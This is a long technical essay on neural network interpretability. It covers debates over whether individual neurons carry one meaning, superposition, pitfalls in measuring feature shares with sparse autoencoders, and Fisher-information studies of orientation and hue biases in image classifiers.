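Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the essay significantly changes the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless description could have a very different role when it is active alongside others.

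Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata and his colleagues published a technical companion in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues take this as evidence that weak activations matter little, which supports Cammarata's focus on strong ones.

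They then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes*, according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Two texts can therefore share a mode even if they seem unrelated to a reader. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

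They also tested whether written descriptions of neurons were accurate. A language model that read the descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, random text will seldom mention it, and telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. In a more demanding test, a model used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token. In the range of strong activations, replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most such a replacement could repair.

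inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. This research group tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one has to keep for every token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the fraction fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (non-expert) models they tested.

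The group also found that the original measurement by Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert, which processes every token. Counting it raises the fraction of active neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking the neurons in a single list instead lowers the fraction to 12%.

These results make it harder to claim that large models are simple to read, because nobody can inspect 286,000 neurons by hand for each token. They don't show that individual neurons have several meanings, since a larger model could also need more neurons per token if each one covers something narrower, as Cammarata's car neurons do. The group plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

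### What it means for a neuron to have one meaning

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

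*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes, for example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to two unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

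Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

So two careful counts of the same layer could disagree. A count based on inputs might assign the "John" neuron to computer security, religion or both, while a count based on outputs would assign it to the name. Which one to use depends on whether the question is about what the network detects in its inputs or what it produces.

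### Why polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. One is the earlier example of two features at right angles to each other that run diagonally across the same two units.

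A unit can also look polysemantic because the network doesn't represent features as directions. For example, three units that are each either on or off have eight possible patterns, enough to give each of eight dog breeds its own. Each unit is then on for four breeds that may have nothing special in common, even though the layer isn't adding up overlapping directions.

The remaining possibility is that the network represents each thing as a combination of simpler properties. If it represents both a cat's face and a car partly by their V shape, the V-shape unit responds to both. Someone looking at the unit will call it polysemantic if they label the images by object, but not if they label them by shape. Cammarata interprets the cat-and-car unit this way.

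He also rejects the example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues had described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which they thought later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example. If he is right, this removes an early piece of evidence for superposition, but it does not affect the toy models or the overlap measurements of Liu and colleagues.

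Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, a transformer could still have superposition in its residual stream. The residual stream of Qwen3-32B has 5,120 dimensions, and each of the model's 1.6 million neurons adds to it along its own direction. Unless the vast majority of these neurons duplicate features that others represent, the residual stream has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Liu and colleagues also found overlapping directions for tokens in the residual stream. Neuron counts would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, but they would still not show how the residual stream's capacity is divided among features.

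### A test for candidate units

Researchers could also decide what a good unit for counting must do before testing neurons and other candidates against it. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose two criteria, fidelity and stability. They start from the same sum of directions as Elhage and colleagues, but require that only a few be active at once.

*Fidelity* measures how well the candidate units can rebuild the network's activations. It is 1 when they rebuild the activations perfectly and 0 when they do no better than always using the average activation. Neurons do well almost automatically, because a layer's activations are a list of its neurons' values.

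*Stability* measures whether one can tell the units apart when several are active together. Suppose that at most K units are active at once, and that μ is the largest overlap between any two of them. Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of units is distinguishable from every other if

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

Units can overlap more when fewer of them are active at once. If up to three are active, the overlap has to stay below 1/5, and if up to 50 are active, it has to stay below 1/99, or about 0.01. This measure of overlap depends on the network's actual activations, so two neurons can overlap even though their axes are at right angles.

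A single badly overlapping pair would break this condition, so Hu and colleagues replace the largest overlap and the largest number of active units with their values at some percentile, such as the 90th. Stability is the highest percentile at which the condition still holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means the units are distinct enough that each could have one meaning, but doesn't prove that each does.

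In three language models, neurons had high fidelity but low stability. The published SAE dictionaries that Hu and colleagues tested were more stable but less faithful. The best results came from SAEs they trained themselves, in which a unit activates only when its response passes a learned positive or negative threshold. On Wikipedia text in Gemma2-2B, these reached a fidelity of 0.97 and a stability of nearly 1, compared with 0.76 and 0.67 for the larger published dictionary. The new design explains only a small part of that gap, because an established SAE type that they trained under their own conditions reached 0.95 and 0.98.

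The low stability of neurons doesn't directly contradict Cammarata. Hu and colleagues use "neuron" for each coordinate of whatever representation they are analysing, while Cammarata and Tigges study the hidden units of MLPs. Hidden units can be clean even when the coordinates of another part of the network, such as the residual stream, are not. Another difference is that Hu and colleagues tested whether units are distinguishable, while Tigges and colleagues examined what neurons do in the model's computation.

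Units that pass both tests still don't correspond one to one with human concepts. Hu and colleagues compared their units with HowNet, a database in which experts break down word meanings into basic components. A few units matched one component completely, but more often several units from different layers represented a component together. A concept counted as having five units might therefore have five distinguishable parts, and the count would partly depend on how finely the method divides the concept.

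## Measuring shares with sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1's curve detectors are neurons that each respond most strongly to curves at one orientation, but some orientations have no detector. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and tested the dictionary entries on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some entries closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. A count of neurons would give those curves no share, although combinations of neurons carry information about them.

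Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into one entry for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties, the double-curve entry weakened and the two single-curve entries strengthened. These results are examples from what Gorton calls a very early report, so they don't show how often an SAE improves on a neuron count.

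In language models, most dictionary entries don't correspond to any one neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of entries from their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the entries, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### From activations to shares

Measuring shares with an SAE takes four steps:

1. Run a large sample of inputs through the network and record the layer's activations.
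2. Train an SAE to rebuild those activations from a few dictionary entries at a time.
3. Group the entries by concept.
4. Add up the activation of each concept's entries, and divide by the total for all entries.

The choice of sample affects the result, because a concept that appears more often in the sample will usually get a larger share. Gorton sampled strong activations more often to avoid using computing time on plain backgrounds. That helps find features, but shares calculated from such a sample would overstate whatever causes strong activations. The last step therefore needs a sample that reflects the inputs we want to describe.

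As formulas, the SAE's encoder and decoder are:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the layer's activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version, zᵢ is the activation of entry i, eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant and dᵢ is the entry's direction. Many SAEs also add a constant to ĥ. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leads to fewer active entries and less accurate rebuilding. Fixing the length of each direction, for example at 1, stops training from reducing the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction, which wouldn't change what the SAE rebuilds. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

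The penalty also makes the SAE understate the shares of weak features, even when it finds the right directions. Suppose an entry's direction is at right angles to the others and the true strength of its feature is s. The loss from this entry is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest when the activation z is s − λ/2. With λ = 1, features with strengths of 4 and 1 get activations of 3.5 and 0.5. Their true shares are 80% and 20%, but the measured shares are 87.5% and 12.5%. At the same λ, a feature with a strength below 0.5 gets an activation of 0.

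The third step usually relies on descriptions that people or language models write after looking at inputs that activate each entry. To find entries for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active entries at the last token. A language model described each entry, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept.

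Naming an entry after its strongest examples can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" entry is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Suppose an entry has an activation of 10 on each of 10 tokens about the bridge and 1 on each of 100 other tokens. Half of its total activation then comes from other text, so counting all of it toward the bridge's share would give twice the correct figure.

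### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use these shares to estimate how many features a layer represents. Entry i's share pᵢ is its total activation over the sample, divided by the total for all entries. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the activation is spread, and convert it into a number of *effective features*, F:

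H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F = e^H

If all entries have equal shares, F is the number of entries. If one entry has all the activation, F is 1. For example, suppose a dictionary has four entries with total activations of 400, 200, 100 and 100:

| | Dogs | Cats | Cars | Trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share p | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| −p ln p | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 1.213 |

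F is e^1.213, or about 3.36. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons N and take a result above 1 as a sign of superposition. If this layer has two neurons, each carries about 1.68 effective features.

Other formulas give rare features more or less weight. Counting every active entry equally gives 4, while 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares gives about 2.91. A report of "effective features" therefore needs to include the formula used.

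Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This is better understood as an analogy than a literal count. If the four features in the example vary independently, keeping them fully separate takes four perpendicular directions, however unevenly the network uses them. The formula for F also leaves out the angles between directions, which the capacity formula depends on. An entry's share of activation measures how much the network uses it on the sample, not how much it overlaps with other entries.

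To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 known features into five units. They trained an SAE with 40 entries on each model and compared the measure's estimates with reference values from the model's weights. The correlation of 0.94 shows that the measure rises and falls with the reference values. It doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

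The choice of penalty can also change the result. In a network with 64 hidden units, Bereska and colleagues increased the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 entries. F levelled off with a moderate penalty but kept growing with a weak one, because the SAE divided features into ever smaller pieces. With a very strong penalty, the features disappeared. They recommend using F to compare networks measured with the same SAE settings, rather than as a literal count of features.

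### What the measure found

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure in several small experiments, which they describe as exploratory. In one, they studied dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. Stronger dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, with the largest effect in narrow networks, possibly because each feature has to occupy several units to survive the random switching, which leaves less room for other features.

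Another experiment followed a network that learned addition with remainders, where numbers wrap around after 53 as hours do on a clock. Such networks can show *grokking*, where they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. The number of effective features fell sharply at that point, which fits the idea that the network replaced many memorised answers with a more compact rule.

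They also measured every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The number of effective features was highest in the second MLP block, fell in the middle layers, and rose again before a final drop. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had the fewest. The paper gives the peak as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a caption. Each block has 512 outputs, so these figures correspond to about 11 or 20 effective features per output. Because the two figures disagree, the shape of the curve across layers is more useful than the height of the peak.

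Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. These were the most surprising results, because Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks easier to fool, which implies that this training should reduce superposition. The number rose up to twofold when networks had two categories to tell apart and fell by as much as 60% when they had ten. Wider networks were more likely to show an increase. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that protect against altered images, while networks without it reduce their features. Several patterns remain unexplained, including cases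 where mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it.

### How often a concept occurs

Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that whether a dictionary has an entry for a concept depends strongly on how often the concept occurs in text. They looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had an entry, while rare ones did not.

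In each category, a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a similar frequency, slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries (those that are not dead). The smallest dictionary had about 1 million live entries and the largest about 12 million, so a concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would probably have an entry in the largest but not in the smallest. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries.

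A concept without a dictionary entry can still be present in the network. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. A combination of other entries can also represent a concept. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

In the toy models, the network itself gave rare features less room or none. A dictionary's coverage can't show whether this happens in Claude, because the SAE was trained on text much like Claude's own training text. A rare concept might have no entry because Claude barely represents it, or because the SAE's training text had too few examples of it.

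In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) showed that the SAE alone can cause such gaps. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, making some directions much more frequent than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary entries on them. Two common types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The true directions were random and independent, unlike features in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models. Still, a map based on an SAE could show large shares for common features even if the network represented common and rare features alike.

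### Splitting one feature into many

Larger dictionaries often replace one entry with several narrower ones, a pattern called *feature splitting*. Claude's smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also contain some new entries. The two larger ones had a group of entries about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

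More entries about San Francisco might reflect finer distinctions in the network, but the training loss can also split one feature into several entries by itself. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with only two true features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two.

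Splitting affects some measures more than others. Suppose the dog entry in the example above splits into one for large dogs and one for small dogs, each with half of the original activation. The number of dog entries doubles and F rises from 3.36 to 4.76, though the network has not changed, but their combined share stays at 1/2. Adding up activation by concept is therefore safer than counting entries, as long as only one of the split entries is active at a time.

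*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) detects splits with probes that can use only a limited number of entries. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, a probe with two entries recognised words beginning with L much better than a probe with one. One entry responded to capital L and the other to lower-case l, so both belong in the same group.

### Absorbing one feature into another

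Another distortion, *feature absorption*, can occur when one feature always comes with a broader one. Chanin and colleagues found an entry in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that seems to respond to words beginning with S but does not activate on the word "short". A separate entry for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "begins with S" direction. When they removed that part and repeated their ablation test, the "short" entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

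The sparsity penalty causes this, because one active entry costs less than two. Suppose a sample of 100 photographs has 20 dogs, ten of which are terriers, and 20 cats. The network represents "dog", "terrier" and "cat" along perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a strength of 1 when present. An SAE could have one entry for each. Alternatively, the terrier entry could point halfway between the "dog" and "terrier" directions, and the dog entry could stay silent for terriers. The terrier entry then needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both features. These are the total activations and shares:

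| | Dog entry | Terrier entry | Cat entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 50 |
| With absorption | 10 (23%) | 14.1 (32%) | 20 (45%) | 44.1 |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty and makes the dog entry look much less important. Adding the terrier entry to the dogs' share corrects most of the error, but the combined share is still 55%, compared with 60% without absorption.

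Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate in the first-letter task reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The test depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and it is unclear how far the figure applies to other concepts. Smaller dictionaries, by contrast, tend to merge features that often appear together, so there may be no dictionary size at which the entries match the network's features.

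### Many entries for one curved family

The network represents some ranges of values as curves. For example, representations of the months can lie on a circle in two dimensions. Two coordinates are enough to describe any point on the circle, but an SAE may use many entries.

The penalty again helps explain why. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1. Four entries, one in each direction along the two axes, could rebuild every point exactly. But two of them would usually be active at once, with activations that add up to about 1.27 on average. If the SAE has many entries around the circle, the nearest one alone can approximate each point, with an activation of at most 1. For points spread evenly around the circle, 12 such entries leave about 2.3% of the variation unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. Each extra entry improves the approximation, so there is no obvious number at which to stop.

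Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE. They measured how well groups of entries could rebuild families such as years. Accuracy kept improving as they added entries, far past the number of dimensions the family occupies. Individual entries typically covered a small part of the range, and several could cover the same part. Most of the dictionaries had some entries for years in a particular decade and others for years with a particular final digit.

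This makes a curved family look larger than it is. A map that counts entries might give months 12 or 24 entries, while one that counts dimensions would give them 2 dimensions. F has the same problem, because 12 equally active entries contribute as much to it as 12 unrelated features. In a dictionary of fixed size, using more entries to cover the months more finely also leaves fewer for other features.

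To correct for this, we first need to recognise that the entries belong together. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, statistics on which entries are active together separated colours, days and temperatures, but looking for entries with similar directions did not.

InceptionV1's missing curve detectors may be partly an example of the same effect, since orientation is also continuous. If one neuron responds to curves at 0° and another to curves at 45°, a combination of the two could respond most strongly to orientations in between. Gorton's entries show that the layer carries information about curves in the gaps, but not that the network has a separate feature for each of those orientations.

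### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a good method should produce very different results for trained and untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on both versions of each model.

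A language model then wrote a description of each sampled entry. To score the description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the entry. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions were very similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the random ones.

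This is probably because text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network can preserve some of that sparsity, so an SAE can find an entry that responds to "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Dogs could therefore get a measurable share in a random network, and a larger one if the word is more common in the sample.

Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models, in how each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread with the same entropy formula as above. An entry that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In trained models, this entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if entries became more abstract. In random models, it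 tended to be lower and did not increase.

Tests with known answers also separate trained from random networks. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) examined a model trained to predict chess moves. Karvonen and colleagues used dictionary entries to work out where the pieces were, scoring the result from 0 to 1. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the SAEs had captured real information about the board but missed some of it.

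### Checks to ask for

A map of shares should include an entry for the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% was not assigned to any concept. Larger dictionaries may not close this gap. Shi and colleagues report that, for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to dictionaries of different sizes levels off at about 19% unexplained, although this is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. If the SAE assigns 6% of the activation it explains to dogs and 4% to cats, a large unexplained part could easily reverse their order.

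The results should also hold across dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and random starting weights. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the entries in one dictionary had a fairly close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. In another study, the entries that did not reappear mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns and contributed little. Totals for a concept may therefore be more stable than individual entries, but researchers need to show this for the concepts on their map.

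Each group of entries needs testing on inputs with and without the concept it is named for. If the group activates when the concept is absent, its name is misleading, and if it stays inactive when the concept is present, the cause is absorption or missing entries. A probe trained directly on the layer's activations helps identify these misses. If the probe detects dogs in photographs where no dog entry activates, the network represents dogs there and the SAE has missed them.

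Finally, researchers should repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same inputs and SAE settings. If dogs have twice as large a share as cats in both versions, the ratio probably comes from the data or the method. If the ratio appears only in the trained network, training is a more likely explanation.

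## Measuring distortion along a range of inputs

People notice a slight tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one, a bias that researchers call the oblique effect. An artificial network can be uneven in the same way. Neuron counts and dictionary shares don't reveal such distortion. To find it, researchers change one property in small steps and measure the layer's response at each point:

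1. Make inputs that differ only in the chosen property, such as striped images at every angle from 0° to 179°.
2. Run them through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Measure how far the activations move at each step.
4. Compare this movement with an assumed amount of noise, which gives the Fisher information at each angle.

*Fisher information* measures how precisely someone could read a small change in the input from noisy activations. For a single unit, it is

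J = (change in average activation per step)² / (variance of the noise)

If the units' noise is independent, the layer's Fisher information, J, is the sum of its units' Fisher information. The discrimination threshold, which is the smallest change in the input anyone could reliably detect, can't be lower than a constant divided by √J.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, each with a noise variance of 1. Near vertical, turning an edge by 1° changes their activations by 3 and 4, so J is 9 + 16 = 25 and √J is 5. Near the diagonal, the same turn changes them by 0.6 and 0.8, so both J and √J are 1. The best possible threshold is therefore five times larger near the diagonal. With this kind of noise, √J is the distance the activations move per degree.

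A trained network usually has no noise of its own, since the same image always produces the same activations. Researchers have to choose a noise model, and three choices are common:

| Assumed noise | Fisher information of one unit | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of 1 in every unit | slope² | How far the activations move |
| Variance equal to the unit's average activation (Poisson noise) | slope² / average activation | Precision if the units were as irregular as many biological neurons |
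| Variation among different images with the same angle | slope² / variance across images | How reliably one can read the angle when other things also change |

### Why common values should get finer discrimination

Neuroscientists have worked out how a system with limited resources should divide its precision. The simplest version of their analysis fixes the total of √J over the whole range, which means fixing the number of steps the layer can distinguish. If a layer can distinguish 60 steps across 180°, the steps could all be 3° wide, or they could be narrower at some angles and wider at others.

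The best division depends on the goal. One common goal is to maximise the information that the activations carry about the angle. When noise is low, this means maximising

p₁ ln √J₁ + p₂ ln √J₂ + …

where p is how common each angle is. The solution takes three steps:

1. Adding a tiny amount to √J at one angle raises the sum by p/√J times that amount, because the slope of ln x is 1/x.
2. At the best division, moving precision from one angle to another can't raise the sum, so p/√J must be the same at every angle.
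3. √J is therefore proportional to p, and the threshold is proportional to 1/p.

This is the same reasoning as the rule of equal marginal returns for capacity. In the layer with 60 steps, suppose each angle in one half of the range is twice as common as each angle in the other half. The common half should get 40 steps and the rare half 20. The thresholds are then 90°/40 = 2.25° and 90°/20 = 4.5°, so an angle that is twice as common gets half the threshold. Every step also covers 1/60 of the inputs.

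Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, derived this law for a population of neurons that each respond most strongly to one preferred value. The population has a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average rate of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send). It can pack more neurons into part of the range, as the visual cortex does for the centre of gaze, or change how strongly the neurons fire. The best combination differs between goals:

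| Goal | Density of neurons | Peak firing rate | Threshold | Threshold of a value that is twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise information | ∝ p | Constant | ∝ 1/p | 50% |
| Minimise the average squared threshold | ∝ p^(1/2) | ∝ p^(−1/2) | ∝ p^(−1/4) | 84% |

Minimising the average squared threshold spreads precision more evenly, because very high thresholds at rare values would greatly raise the average. More generally, if the goal depends on the average of J^α, with α below 1/3, the threshold is proportional to p^(1/(3α − 1)). Setting α to −1 gives the exponent of −1/4 in the table.

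The exponent also depends on the budget. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, solved the problem for a fixed total of √J and a wide range of goals. When the goal is to minimise squared thresholds and there is no penalty on activity, their solution makes the threshold proportional to p^(−1/3), so a value that is twice as common gets 79% of the threshold instead of 84%. When activity is penalised, the best code assigns few inputs to the heavily penalised levels of activity. Those inputs end up further apart, so the code discriminates between them more finely than their frequency alone would predict.

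The shape of the units' responses also matters. Some neurons have no preferred value and respond more strongly as the stimulus increases, for example as contrast rises. For these, Ganguli and Simoncelli found that the information-maximising threshold at a given value is proportional to √(1 − P)/p, where P is the fraction of inputs below that value. A value with three quarters of the inputs below it would then have half the threshold of an equally common value at the bottom of the range.

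*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) reports four comparisons with data from brains, in which the information goal explained about 8 to 13 percentage points more of the variation in tuning width (how broad a range of values each neuron responds to) than minimising squared thresholds did. An image classifier is a different case because its training rewards correct labels and doesn't directly reward information about edge angles.

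### Edge angles and hues in image classifiers

Image classifiers discriminate common angles more finely than rare ones. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. They showed each network small striped patches at different angles, measured the slope of each unit's response with respect to angle, and summed the squared slopes across each layer. This sum equals Fisher information if every unit has noise with a variance of 1. All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, the most common edge angles in photographs, and the pattern was stronger in deeper layers.

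The extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal edges disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights, and networks with random weights didn't show it. Networks trained on photographs rotated by 45° became more sensitive to diagonal edges but kept some of their extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal ones. Part of the bias therefore comes from the network's design. One cause the researchers identified was overlapping pooling, in which a network summarises overlapping regions of neighbouring positions on a square grid.

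Hue gives a cleaner test, because a square grid shouldn't favour one colour over another. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that are common in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every training image by 90° and retrained the network, its sensitivity profile shifted correspondingly. They generally measured only one trained network per condition, so the results don't show how much the profiles vary between training runs.

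These networks have more units in their inner layers than the input has pixels, so a shortage of units doesn't easily explain the pattern. Benjamin and colleagues instead attribute it to the order in which networks learn. They studied a linear network (one without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps) that has to reproduce small images. The network is large enough to copy every image perfectly, which would make it equally sensitive to every change in an image.

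Training strengthens some patterns faster than others, though. In the single-layer version, the strength σ with which the network reproduces a pattern grows at a rate of λ(1 − σ), where λ reflects how much the pattern varies across the training images. Sensitivity to the pattern is σ². If two patterns start at zero and have λ values of 2 and 1, their sensitivities change like this:

| Training time | Sensitivity, λ = 2 | Sensitivity, λ = 1 | Ratio |
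|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The distortion is large early in training and disappears only after infinite training. *Representation Biases* similarly reports that features learned first tend to be favoured in a representation, which is one reason variance is a poor guide to a feature's importance.

Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, say the flattening happened once Benjamin and colleagues' network had fully converged. In the original study, however, the flattening is the mathematical limit of the linear model, and Benjamin and colleagues did not report a flattened profile for edge angles. Jeon and colleagues argue that a lasting bias needs a structural constraint, such as a bottleneck. They trained a network that compresses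 each image of stripes into five numbers and then rebuilds it. Horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common in training, and √J still peaked at those angles after 20,000 training steps. This fits their argument but doesn't prove that the bottleneck was responsible, since the network also differed from the linear model in its design, training goal and data.

Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether networks are more sensitive to common angles only because those angles are more useful for the task. They trained a small network to sort stripes into 60 groups by angle, with the most common angle appearing three times as often as the rarest. They then removed a larger share of the correct labels for common angles, so that the whole dataset contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. However, being common did not increase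 sensitivity to an angle if its labels contained no information.

### Training on rotated photographs

*Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) tested the role of experience by training 12 VGG-16 networks, four on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5° and four on photographs rotated by 45°. Henderson and Serences masked each photograph with a soft-edged circle, because its straight borders would otherwise add vertical and horizontal edges. They also skipped the usual random left-right flips, which would have reversed the tilt in half of the rotated images.

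To measure Fisher information, they filtered other photographs so that each contained edges in only a narrow range of angles. They made four sets, each with 48 images for every whole degree from 0° to 179°. For each unit, they calculated the slope from images 4° apart and used the variation among the images at each angle as the noise.

In the deeper layers, the peaks in Fisher information moved with the rotation of the training photographs. Henderson and Serences summarised their height as

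bias = (J near the common angles − J at other angles) / (J near the common angles + J at other angles)

A bias of 0 means no difference in Fisher information, and a bias of 0.5 means it is three times as high near the common angles. Random networks also had a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal in their later layers, but in the deepest layer it was less than a fifth of the bias in a standard trained VGG-16.

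The profiles did not match the information-maximising law exactly. The law predicts that Fisher information is highest at the most common angles, but it peaked about 5° to either side, with a dip in between. The dip arose because many units had narrow response curves that peaked exactly at the most common angles. These curves are flat at the top, so a small tilt there barely changes a unit's activation. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network may be better suited to detecting common edges than to measuring their exact angle. People usually show a single peak at each common angle, although experiments with people use fewer images and coarser steps.

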